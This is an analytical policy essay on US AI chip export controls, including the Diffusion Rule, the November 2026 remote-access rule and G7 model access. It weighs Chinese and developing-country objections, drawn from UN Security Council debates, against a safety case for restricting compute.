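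A weaker version of the premise is easier to defend. A lead lets the leading country slow down if AI begins to look dangerous, whether or not it plans to now. A country whose rival is a month behind has little time to stop and investigate. The value of the lead depends on whether the leading country would recognise the danger in time and act on it.

### "Overstretching" national security

President Xi Jinping made the main Chinese objection to security controls at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, Xi (2026) called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". He did not name the United States or mention chips. Ng and Chan called the objection a longstanding Chinese complaint and connected it to US technology restrictions.

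The complaint predates the speech. In July 2023, Zhang told the UN Security Council that certain developed countries sought "technological hegemony" and used "different pretexts to maliciously obstruct" the technological development of others. The Chinese text of the Global AI Governance Initiative, released three months later, also contains the word for "maliciously".

A harsher statement on the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs website accuses "individual countries" of using national security as an excuse to "unscrupulously strangle other countries' high-tech businesses". It calls the connection between these practices and national security "far-fetched" and says their real purpose is to consolidate a technology monopoly and contain other countries' development.

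This is mainly a charge about motive, and a policy adopted for bad reasons can still work. Even if Washington cared only about Nvidia's and OpenAI's profits, denying chips to Chinese laboratories could slow the arrival of dangerous AI.

The safety case assumes that the leading country will use its lead to make AI safer, and that country's motive affects whether it will. A government that wants commercial dominance will probably use a longer lead to increase that dominance. China's charge that the United States wants such dominance undermines the safety case if it is accurate, but Chinese officials have generally used it to argue that the controls are unfair.

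China does not object to treating AI as a security matter. Zhang reminded the Council that China had held an informal meeting on emerging technologies during its presidency in 2021, and warned that misuse of AI by terrorists or extremists would seriously threaten international peace and security. Beijing has also accepted that states may control dual-use goods as necessary. It disputes how far a government may go in the name of security, but its charge of "overstretching" includes no test for deciding that.

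The safety case extends the usual idea of security a long way. Traditional export controls concern weapons or their known ingredients, while the safety case concerns systems that nobody has built yet and a failure that their developers would not intend. The charge of overstretching is therefore understandable, but extending the idea could be justified if Bengio and Zeng are right about the danger.

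Some developing countries share a milder form of China's worry. Brazil's representative, França Danese, told the same 2023 meeting that countries should be careful "not to overly securitize the topic", because AI's most significant effects would probably come from its peaceful uses. He was arguing that the General Assembly suited the subject better than the Security Council, and he did not criticise export controls.

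### One country's security and another's

In the sentence about overstretching, Xi also asked countries to oppose "placing one country's security over that of others". Here he objects to the premise that a state is entitled to reduce the danger at others' expense.

Advocates of the safety case can reasonably reply that an AI system that escaped human control would threaten people in Shanghai as much as people in San Francisco, so a policy that prevented it would protect both. On this view, the United States is not putting its own security first with chip controls, just as a country is not doing so when it keeps a dangerous virus in a locked laboratory.

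The reply works only for the danger of misaligned AI. The controls' official military purpose is to keep computing power from China's armed forces, which Beijing can reasonably see as a gain for American security and a loss for its own. Since the same licence rule serves both purposes, Chinese officials have little reason to believe it exists for their benefit.

They could turn this into the stronger objection that denying China chips might increase the risk of a catastrophe. A government that feels threatened may develop AI faster, test it less and share fewer of its safety findings. Fu Cong, Zhang's successor, came close to this argument at the UN Security Council in December 2024, when he said that countries should respect one another's security concerns to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. But he was talking about military uses of AI and did not apply the point to chips.

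Ghana's representative, Mr Agyeman, had described the mechanism more fully in 2023. He told the UN Security Council that when states seek an advantage through new weapons, other states make an equal effort to cancel it, and he cited the history of nuclear weapons. He was talking about autonomous weapons, but the reasoning applies to any technology that a rival considers vital. The chip dispute shows some sign of it, since Ng and Chan report that American restrictions have spurred China to develop its own technology. Their report does not show that Chinese laboratories have become less careful as a result, which is the question that matters most to the safety case.

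### Insecurity from lack of development

Another possible answer is that keeping countries poor or dependent makes the world less safe, so anyone weighing the benefits of denying chips must also weigh this harm. Chinese ambassadors came close to making this argument at the Council's 2023 and 2024 meetings. Zhang said that China would "continue to prioritize development" in AI while maintaining common security, and Fu asked countries to give security and development equal attention.

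Other speakers were more explicit. At the UN Security Council in December 2024, Secretary-General António Guterres said a world of AI haves and have-nots would be one of "perpetual instability". Algeria's ambassador said the AI divide concerned sovereignty and security as well as machines. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, called growing technological inequality one of the main threats connected with AI.

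Algeria raised the subject again in September 2025. Its foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said that Africa had 18 per cent of the world's population but only 1 per cent of its data storage and processing capacity, according to the United Nations' summary of the debate, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. He added that Africa refused to become a "lab rat" for testing the technology.

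These speakers identify a real harm, but it doesn't refute any of the first four premises of the safety case. Denying chips could both lower the risk of an AI catastrophe and raise the risk of unrest in countries that fall behind. A government would then have to weigh these risks, and its decision would depend on how likely it thought the catastrophe was. American rules also explain only a small part of why Africa is behind, since its shortage of data centres is much older than the chip controls.

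A related argument is that a country without AI capacity cannot manage AI risk. Sierra Leone's ambassador, Michael Kanu, made this argument most clearly in the 2024 debate, when he warned that countries with weak digital infrastructure were vulnerable to AI-enabled disinformation. He said capacity-building should give them the expertise, regulations and institutions to manage such risks. Clark made a similar point about rich countries in 2023, when he said companies had an information advantage over governments because nobody had agreed on how to test frontier systems.

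This argument is stronger in practice than the general one about instability, because a regulator that cannot test a model has to trust its seller. But testing a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so the argument supports giving countries enough compute, staff and access to examine AI systems much more than it supports a right to train the largest ones.

It also applies better to Sierra Leone than to China, which Fu described to the Council as "a major AI Power". China could argue that a laboratory short of chips will devote them to improving its product and cut its safety research. That would be a serious objection, because it implies that denying chips makes the second most advanced AI country less safe. Neither Zhang nor Fu raised it in the Council.

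### Who may make the rules

Chinese diplomats argue most consistently that a few countries should not make rules for everyone else. In December 2024 Fu told the UN Security Council that AI was "not a cake to be divided among a small group of people". He said that a handful of countries should not decide how AI is governed and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing it. He opposed decoupling, "small enclaves with high walls" and ideological barriers that undermined the right of all countries to use emerging technologies "on an equal footing".

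Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu made a similar argument at two UN meetings in September 2025. At the Security Council on 24 September, he said the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). The next day he called for sovereign equality and "equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits", according to the ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025). He also spoke of the rights of all countries to develop AI, whereas Fu had spoken of a right to use technology.

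This answer rejects the premise about entitlement, and it has some support from safety research. Bengio told the Council that the concentration of power was itself one of the major risks of advanced AI, and that capable models could shift power to a few companies, countries or individuals. Denying chips to rivals deliberately concentrates AI. Someone who trusts the leader may accept this to avoid a worse danger, but most of the countries in the chamber had no say in choosing the leader.

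The weakness of the Chinese position is that multilateral rules may come too late. Bengio said in 2025 that AI might surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in five to ten years. A month earlier, the General Assembly had created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance. Both can inform governments, but neither can stop a training run. The Security Council can issue binding decisions, but any of its five permanent members, including China and the United States, can veto them.

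Not all of China's partners want a strong international body. In 2023 Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, told the UN Security Council that his country opposed supranational oversight of AI and that just establishing the nature of the risks would probably take years. If only multilateral rules are legitimate and some governments will not accept effective ones, companies will keep building more powerful AI with very little restraint.

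Agyeman of Ghana offered a better argument for consensus, saying that without it the world would find it difficult to limit AI technologies at all. The argument concerns effectiveness as well as fairness. The United States and its allies can restrict chips because they control much of the supply chain, but that control will weaken if China builds its own. A limit that China had helped to write might last longer.

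### The American replies

The record contains little direct argument between the two governments. Jeffrey DeLaurentis, the American representative, spoke immediately after Zhang in July 2023 and did not respond to his remarks about hegemony and technological barriers. DeLaurentis noted the Council's experience with dual-use technology and promoted an American declaration on responsible military AI. He also said that no state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people", which many listeners would have taken as a criticism of China.

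Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the December 2024 meeting of the UN Security Council and spoke before Fu. He said that repressive governments were using AI to target journalists and dissidents, and that countries with leading technology companies had to do more to prevent abuse. He also said that the United States was improving access to AI by offering training, local datasets and tools for developers, but he did not mention chips.

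Blinken's remarks suggest the United States could reply to China that it shares the benefits of AI while withholding what a dangerous government could misuse. This would partly answer the complaint about poorer countries. But training and tools let people use AI that others have built, and China claims that every country has a right to build it too.

Russia raised export controls more directly than China did. Nebenzia complained that BIS had blacklisted four more Russian technology companies eight days earlier, and he contrasted this with the American AI resolution's call for a "non-discriminatory business environment". His example was awkward because one of the four, NtechLab, specialises in facial recognition, which is well suited to the surveillance that Blinken had condemned.

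By September 2025, the American position had changed under the Trump administration. The US representative told the Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI governance, according to the United Nations summary. The representative said broad overregulation would encourage centralisation and increase the danger of governments using AI "for tyranny and conquest", and listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the "ideological fixations" that endangered progress.

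That last remark damages the safety case for chip controls more than anything China said in 2023 or 2024, because the government that enforces the controls had dismissed the kind of danger the safety case is based on. It is hard to see why that government would then use its margin to prevent the danger. The military justification still holds, because a state can want to stay ahead of China's armed forces without worrying about alignment. Supporters of the safety case can still hope that the government will change its mind and still have its margin when it does.

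The US has since become more willing to talk. Ng and Chan reported that after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI development and governance.

### Sparing ordinary development

Defenders of chip controls can answer much of the complaint that controls hold back development by proposing to limit them to the largest training runs. A hospital that uses AI to read scans does not need tens of thousands of processors, and neither does a university that adapts an existing model to a local language. If the danger comes from the most powerful systems, a narrow rule would keep most of the safety benefit while doing little harm to development.

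The American rule of November 2026 on rented compute partly does this, because it applies only above a threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance. That equals about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. A cluster at the threshold, training at 40 per cent of that speed, would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, which the cluster would need more than a year to reach.

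A Chinese company can therefore rent enough compute for much ordinary work while staying far below what the largest training runs use. The threshold could still restrict services that nobody would call dangerous. Answering questions from hundreds of millions of users takes thousands of chips, even if the company trains nothing, and a limit on quantity does not distinguish this use from training.

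The rules on direct sales are much less selective. A Shanghai hospital that wants one server of leading Nvidia chips needs a licence just as a large AI laboratory does. BIS's practical reason is that chips are small, buyers can resell them, and a hundred modest orders can add up to one large cluster. If BIS exempted small buyers, it would need some way to check where the chips went afterwards.

Even a perfectly narrow rule would have wider effects, because ordinary developers build on the products of the largest training runs. LeCun told the UN Security Council that companies first train a general "foundation model" and then fine-tune it, or train it further, for a particular use. He said developers had published 85,000 models derived from Meta's free Llama family alone. Ng and Chan write that many people in developing countries now find Chinese open-source models appealing, and that these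 are often more affordable than American ones. If chip controls prevented Chinese laboratories from training new foundation models, a startup in Nairobi that had never tried to buy a restricted chip might lose its cheapest option.

The answer also doesn't resolve the complaint about equality. Under a narrow rule, everyone could use AI and build modest systems, but only the United States and the countries it trusted could build the most advanced ones. That would satisfy someone who mainly cares about health and schooling, but it wouldn't meet Fu's demand for an equal footing, and Beijing would probably see it as a technology monopoly.

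### Xi on loss of control

In his Shanghai speech, Xi also warned about AI itself. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and near the end he urged countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He made the remark about overstretching immediately after the passage on human control, so he presented caution about AI and opposition to one-sided security measures as parts of the same position.

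In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, called this Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. Xi had used similar language at a meeting of the party leadership in January, but about future technologies in general. Arcesati doubted that he meant alignment as safety researchers understand it. "Control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

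She saw one hint of a more technical concern in Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), since an inherent risk could be a flaw in a model's design. But an essay in the party's leading theory journal the day before suggested a broad idea of human control that included preserving people's own judgement and power.

In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, focused more on where Xi placed AI safety in his remarks. She wrote that Chinese leaders used to leave the subject to the end of a speech or mention it briefly with other topics. They treated the safety of foundation models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, but she saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" now that those models are approaching the frontier. She left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic, and noted that China still imposed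 only modest requirements on foundation models.

Xi's diplomats had used this language before he did. In July 2023 Zhang told the UN Security Council that the world must prevent AI from running away "like a wild horse" and must be able "to press the pause button at critical moments". He did not say who would press it. Governments would need some way to make developers pause the largest training runs, and controlling chips is one of the few they already have. China could consistently support such a pause while opposing American controls, but only if it accepted that someone should be able to restrict compute.

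China's acceptance of the danger also changes what advocates of chip controls have to prove. They assume that the leading country would be more careful than its rival. But if both governments fear losing control of AI, an agreement between them might reduce the risk more than a wider lead would. Lu thought AI safety might be one of the few areas where American and Chinese interests begin to overlap, and she saw an opportunity in the dialogue the two governments were preparing.

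### Trading restraint for access

An agreement of this kind could follow the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries would accept limits on dangerous training runs in exchange for reliable access to chips or computing power for everything else. This would address the Chinese complaint about the burden of the controls and, if enough countries negotiated it, the complaint about who decides.

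Speakers in the Council proposed parts of such a bargain:

- In 2023 Guterres supported calls for a UN body inspired partly by the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would help countries gain the benefits of AI and also administer agreed monitoring.
- At the same meeting, Mozambique proposed an intergovernmental treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk, together with a pact for advanced countries to share technological knowledge.
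- In 2024 Ecuador said that geopolitical conflict should not prevent an eventual international regulator for the "physical products that make up artificial intelligence", a description that would cover chips.
- LeCun suggested placing AI supercomputers in several regions so that countries could jointly train a free model, but he attached no limits on what they could train.

None of these proposals made access conditional on restraint. In his 2024 article *Chips for Peace*, Cullen O'Keefe, an American lawyer who works on AI policy, went further by proposing that leading countries regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with other countries, and use their control of the chip supply to stop outsiders from undercutting the agreement. The title recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology.

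O'Keefe's proposal keeps export controls but gives countries outside the frontier something in return. Under it, the leading countries would also restrain themselves, which the present American controls do not require. Beijing would probably object that a small group of countries would start the arrangement and hold the chips, much as it objects to existing export control groups. That objection would be much weaker if China were a founding member with the same obligations as the United States.

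Verification would be difficult. Guterres pointed out in 2023 that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world leaving very little trace. Chips are easier to count than software, but inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Bengio told the United Nations debate in 2025 that governments that do not trust one another need verifiable agreements, and that researchers were working on software and hardware to verify them. Such tools would also make narrow controls more practical, because a seller could supply a large data centre and still detect a forbidden training run.

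The nuclear example poses a particular problem for China's argument because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their weapons while the others renounce them. An AI treaty like this would leave the most powerful systems to the countries that already had them, which is hard to reconcile with an equal right to develop AI. An equal bargain would have to limit American laboratories as well as Chinese ones, and both governments would have to let outsiders inspect their largest data centres.

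## US chip rules that reach third countries

No treaty gives countries access to chips in exchange for restraint, so for now the US government alone decides which countries may buy the best American chips. China's claim that this harms poorer countries is easiest to test where US rules apply to those countries directly.

Some of these rules would have limited how many chips a country could import. Others apply to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries or restrict where Chinese companies can rent compute. An import limit can stop a Brazilian university from building a cluster, whereas a limit on renting to Chinese companies mainly means that a Brazilian data centre loses some customers.

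### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave sellers until 15 May to comply with most of it. BIS already required licences to send advanced AI chips to China and, since October 2023, to several dozen other countries. The new rule extended the requirement to the whole world, with exceptions. The official text, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was required. Officials also wanted the largest chip clusters, which can train the most advanced models, to stay in places they considered safe.

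The rule sorted the world into three groups:

| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | The United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No licence for companies based there, if they certify that they will follow certain conditions |
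| Middle | Most other countries, including India, Brazil, Kenya, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland | Small orders exempt, larger ones licensed up to a national cap, and more for companies that BIS had vetted |
| Embargoed | States under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, plus Macau | Licence required, with a presumption that BIS would refuse it |

Every favoured country was rich, and none was in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia. This gave some support to Guo Jiakun's complaint that AI should not become a game for the wealthy. But BIS also left out rich countries such as Switzerland and Singapore, along with 17 of the European Union's 27 members.

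BIS chose the favoured countries based on whether their governments had acted to stop chips being passed on and whether their companies would use AI to advance the common security interests of the United States and its partners. A country could enforce export controls well and still fail the second criterion, which is closer to a test of alliance than of conduct. Choosing countries this way is hard to reconcile with an equal right to develop AI, even if that right is read narrowly.

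Some of the world's poorest countries, including the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Somalia and South Sudan, were in the embargoed group. BIS had already restricted chip sales to them, and the Diffusion Rule left those restrictions in place. A Congolese hospital that wanted a leading Nvidia server therefore faced the same presumption of denial as a Chinese laboratory. China could emphasize this more than it does, although very few buyers in these countries could afford such a server.

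For the middle group, BIS set its limits in total processing performance. The H100 scores about 15,830 on this measure, which allows a rough conversion into chips:

- **Small orders:** a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million units a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.
- **The national cap:** BIS would normally license up to 790 million units for each country over the whole of 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. It could double the cap for a government that gave assurances about protecting the chips.
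- **Vetted local companies:** each one could build up to 633 million units in a country in early 2025 (about 40,000 H100s), rising in steps to 5.06 billion in 2027 (about 320,000). These chips did not count towards the national cap.
- **Vetted companies from favoured countries:** they could place up to 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one country outside the favoured group, and up to 25 per cent in all such countries together. American companies also had to keep at least half at home.

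The national cap was fairly generous by the standards of January 2025. A country that put all 49,900 chips in one cluster and ran them at 40 per cent of their top speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months. BIS used 10²⁶ training operations as the threshold for the most advanced models, and knew of no published model that had taken more. The cap would have allowed fewer of Nvidia's newer, more powerful chips, but the same total computing power.

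The national cap also stayed fixed, although BIS expected the largest clusters to keep growing. The limits for vetted local companies rose eightfold in two years, and BIS set them about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need. By 2027, one vetted company could have owned more than six times as much compute in a country as all buyers under the national cap combined. BIS wanted the caps to encourage companies to seek vetting, and wrote that they would. To pass, a company had to accept American security conditions and disclose its dealings with governments and armed forces in embargoed countries such as China.

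BIS argued that these controls were compatible with development. It listed personal tutors, better climate models and more productive drug companies as possible benefits of advanced AI, and affirmed American support for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It put no new limits on using American models over the internet, and it exempted models whose developers publish their weights, the numbers that training produces. But for models with unpublished weights trained on more than 10²⁶ operations, it would by default refuse licences to export the weights to companies from outside the favoured group.

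A clinic in Nairobi could therefore have kept using the best American model, but a Kenyan company could not easily have held a copy of it. The rule protected poorer countries' use of AI much better than their chance to own or build the most advanced systems. It also put American cloud companies in a good position in those countries, because they could build there without using up the national cap. That would have further concentrated the global cloud market. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft already control more than two-thirds of it, according to the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

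### A university and a commercial site

The rule would have restricted some buyers, but a lack of money would have restricted others first. Suppose a university in a middle-group country wants 1,000 H100s and a local company wants 100,000. Neither buyer has a Chinese parent, and the country's government has given Washington no assurances.

The costs below are rough assumptions for 2025: $40,000 a chip, including its share of the server and network, and $10 million per megawatt for the building, cooling and power equipment. Each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the rest of the server and the cooling. Electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, and the chips run all year.

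| | University | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Total processing performance | 15.8 million | 1.58 billion |
| Compared with the small-order limit | 59 per cent | 59 times |
| Compared with the national cap | Exempt | Twice the cap |
| American approval | None | Vetting by BIS |
| Power | 1.4 megawatts | 140 megawatts |
| Chips, servers and network | $40 million | $4 billion |
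| Building and power equipment | $14 million | $1.4 billion |
| Electricity per year | $1.2 million | $123 million |

The university would not have needed a licence, but it had to certify that the order would not take it over the annual limit. The seller had to send the certificate to BIS within 30 days and report the shipment. The exemption did not cover sales through distributors, which could have been inconvenient in countries where the manufacturer has no office. For most universities, though, raising $54 million would have been much harder than doing the paperwork.

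The company could not have relied on ordinary licences, because its site needed just over twice the national cap. Even a doubled cap would have fallen about 200 chips short and left nothing for other large buyers until 2028. The company would have had to apply for vetting, and if approved, could have installed about 60,000 H100s by mid-2025, just under 100,000 by the end of the year and the rest in early 2026. That schedule might not have delayed the site much, since one this large takes a long time to build. But Washington could have refused the application or rejected the company's security arrangements.

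A foreign cloud company could have built the site instead, but it would have needed the equivalent of more than 1.4 million H100s worldwide for 100,000 to make up no more than 7 per cent of its computing power. Only the largest American companies were near that size in 2025. The rule would have made it easier for those companies than for a medium-sized foreign competitor to build a large data centre in a poorer country.

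On the same assumptions, reaching the national cap would have cost about $2.7 billion, close to the most that António Guterres proposed as initial funding for the whole Global Fund for AI. Very few low-income countries could have spent that much. The cap would have mattered to India, Brazil and Malaysia, which have large companies and can attract foreign investors, and to rich countries such as Switzerland.

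### Protest and rescission

The Diffusion Rule drew protests from industry and from American partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster. In May 2025 BIS told its enforcement officers not to apply the requirements due to take effect on 15 May. It promised to formally rescind the rule and replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The formal rescission took another 18 months.

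Guo charged in January that the rule would deprive developing countries of their right to technological progress. This was reasonable for those with projects large enough to reach the caps. The rule changed little for China, because Chinese buyers already needed licences. The partners and allies who protested may have agreed with Guo about their own treatment, but they did not necessarily want Washington to sell more chips to China.

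The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The rule's national caps therefore never blocked a shipment, and nobody can blame them for the present shortage of compute in Africa or Latin America. They could have discouraged some investors between January and May 2025, but that would be a much smaller harm than the one Guo described.

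### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

In November 2023, BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country, even if the chips were shipped elsewhere. The Diffusion Rule later added a worldwide licence requirement to the same part of the regulations. When BIS decided not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, some exporters were unsure whether the older requirement still applied.

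BIS said on 31 May 2026 that the license requirement for Chinese-owned companies still applied. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule did not affect it. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) describes the guidance as resolving an ambiguity. A BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the requirements had "been in place since 2023".

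Liu (2026) reported in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and disrupting the global semiconductor supply chain. Trade lawyers and people in the industry told Liu that the practical effect could be much smaller than the dispute suggested. The supply chain charge also appears in the 2023 initiative. It is stronger here than for sales to China itself, because BIS was restricting transactions that might involve only, say, a Taiwanese manufacturer and a buyer in Malaysia.

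The guidance did not limit what Malaysia could import. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* lists Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia as places where a Chinese-owned buyer needs a licence, but the guidance changed nothing for a Malaysian-owned company. Any loss to these countries was indirect, through Chinese investment that went elsewhere or did not happen, so their governments had little reason to treat the guidance as an attack on their right to develop AI.

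In September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended restrictions on certain listed companies to their affiliates, then suspended the change that November for a year. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. If the suspension lapses, more companies in third countries will need licences because of who owns them.

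### "Trusted partners" at the G7

In June 2026 the debate moved from chips to models. At a summit in France, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, discussed whether to give "trusted partners" access to the leading American AI models. On the day the summit ended, Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said Beijing was speeding up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation and invited every country to join. In *China pitches free AI for the developing world*, Stan (2026) contrasts the two approaches and concludes that two systems are forming.

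Access to models matters more to most poor countries than access to chips. A ministry that cannot afford a $54 million cluster can still pay to use a model in someone else's data centre, and the Diffusion Rule deliberately allowed this. A policy that reserved the best models for trusted partners would therefore restrict many countries that no chip rule has affected in practice.

The difficulty is deciding whom to trust. Any government willing to meet the requirements could pass a test based on computer security and safeguards against misuse, whereas a test based on alliances would repeat the Diffusion Rule's division of the world and extend it from building AI to using it. Still, the safety case for some restriction is stronger for models than for chips, because a model that can help its user attack a power grid can do so immediately, while a new owner of chips still has to train a model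 on them.

Wang's invitation was an effective response because it offered membership to every country while the G7 was discussing whom to admit. But joining an organisation does not give a country compute, and cheap or free Chinese models can replace American ones only where they are good enough. The G7 leaders' discussion had not deprived any country of access, so Wang could point to a risk for developing countries but not yet to actual harm.

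### The November 2026 rule

In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule restricting what Chinese companies may rent abroad and what five other countries may import. Liu had reported that June that Chinese technology companies had turned to data centres in South-East Asia to train new models. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as aligning controls on remote access with those on physical shipments, while still promoting American technology abroad for legitimate commercial uses.

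The limit on serving Chinese companies applies everywhere, but it still allows data centres to serve small customers. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could provide about 750 of them to Chinese companies before it needed a licence. BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media use to choose what to show people. This part of the rule does not restrict the use of chips in a host country to serve local hospitals, banks and universities. Data centres that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

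The other part affects the host countries' own buyers. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Sales to companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the seller meets certain reporting conditions.

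That exemption makes the rule harder to defend as even-handed. Under the Diffusion Rule, a Malaysian university could have bought 1,000 H100s without a licence. BIS has now rescinded most of that rule's exceptions, so the university apparently needs a licence, while an American company building a data centre a hundred times the size in the same town does not. BIS could reply that it can question and punish an American company much more easily if the chips disappear. This is a sensible reason to treat the two differently, but it burdens the university for a risk it did nothing to create.

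The Korean news report *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) points out that a licence requirement is not a ban. Its effect depends largely on how quickly BIS decides and how often it refuses. For a $54 million cluster, a six-month delay would waste a tenth of the hardware's useful life if the chips had already arrived at the port, but the loss would be much smaller if the buyer had not yet paid. A university can usually wait, but a commercial data centre that has promised a customer capacity by a certain date may not be able to.

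Washington is also pressing host governments to police their own data centres. BIS wrote that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and might respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower standing in the American export control system. It could also penalise the foreign companies and individuals involved. Export controls usually threaten the buyer or seller, but import restrictions could affect exporters of furniture or rubber unconnected to AI. The measures against countries come closer to economic coercion as the draft covenant on the right to development describes it, because they aim to change another government's behaviour.

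According to Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department also added seven South-East Asian entities to its Entity List on 23 November. Foreign organisations on the list need a licence to receive American goods. One of the seven was Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

### How the host governments responded

The affected governments mostly sought acceptable terms. Gibson (2026), in *US chip crackdown drags Southeast Asia, Brazil into AI fight*, reported that Singapore began talks with Washington about "trusted access" for local companies and that Brazil said it was monitoring developments closely. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported that Singapore was reviewing the rule. 박, citing Reuters, writes that Malaysia said on 12 November, a few days before BIS released the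 rule, that it was considering a law to oversee data centres and the use of high-performance chips.

These responses give China's argument little direct support. Singapore sought better treatment for its own companies, which would leave the restrictions on Chinese companies in place. Malaysia's proposed law could help Washington enforce those restrictions. Neither government has to share the American view of China to act this way. Both depend on American chips, and their data centres would probably benefit more from a private agreement on licences than from a public dispute about rights.

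Gibson notes that when Congress was considering tougher limits in mid-November, China had already warned the United States against further controls. Guo attacked a "technology iron curtain" on 4 December, when the UN adopted China's resolution on peaceful uses. He did not name the five countries. Defending Malaysia's right to import chips for Malaysians would have been easier than defending Chinese companies' access to data centres in Johor, and it might have embarrassed Washington more.

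Gibson reports that spending on data centres in South-East Asia is approaching $30 billion, with about 40 per cent of the region's planned capacity in Malaysia. The Malaysian state of Johor, across the border from Singapore, has more than 8,500 megawatts in the pipeline. A tenth of that would power about 600,000 AI chips drawing 1.4 kilowatts each, 12 times the national cap that the Diffusion Rule would have imposed on Malaysia.

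Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg that the restrictions would reduce demand for AI computing in existing and new data centres. He expected Malaysia to suffer most, but Thailand and Indonesia to be affected too. Nigel Green, whose financial advisory firm deVere Group supplied the comments in Gibson's report, thinks the countries that settle their position with Washington fastest will attract most of the next round of projects.

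When Chinese tenants leave, the host country loses investment and rent, but not necessarily access to AI. A data centre in Johor that trains a model for a company in Beijing brings in money for land and electricity and creates some jobs, but it may do very little for Malaysian developers. The tenants' departure could even make chips cheaper to rent locally for a while. But without a large foreign tenant, investors might never build the site and power line, or train the technicians, that local customers would also use.

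The interests of China and the host countries can also diverge. Rhodium Group describes a possible deal in which Washington would let Chinese companies rent American compute abroad through the largest American cloud providers. The deal would reduce the American advantage over China in compute from 7:1 in 2027 to 5:1 or 3:1 by 2030. China would gain, but independent data centres in Malaysia or Brazil could lose their Chinese customers to American competitors.

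### Where the compute is, and what keeps it there

AI compute is concentrated in a few countries and even fewer companies. Rhodium Group estimated that the United States has about six times the compute available to Chinese firms. China is well ahead of almost everyone else. Algeria's foreign minister told the Security Council that Africa has only about 1 per cent of the world's data storage and processing capacity. According to UNCTAD, Nvidia held 90 per cent of the market for graphics processing units in the third quarter of 2024. A country without compute therefore has few suppliers to choose from, whether or not it needs a licence.

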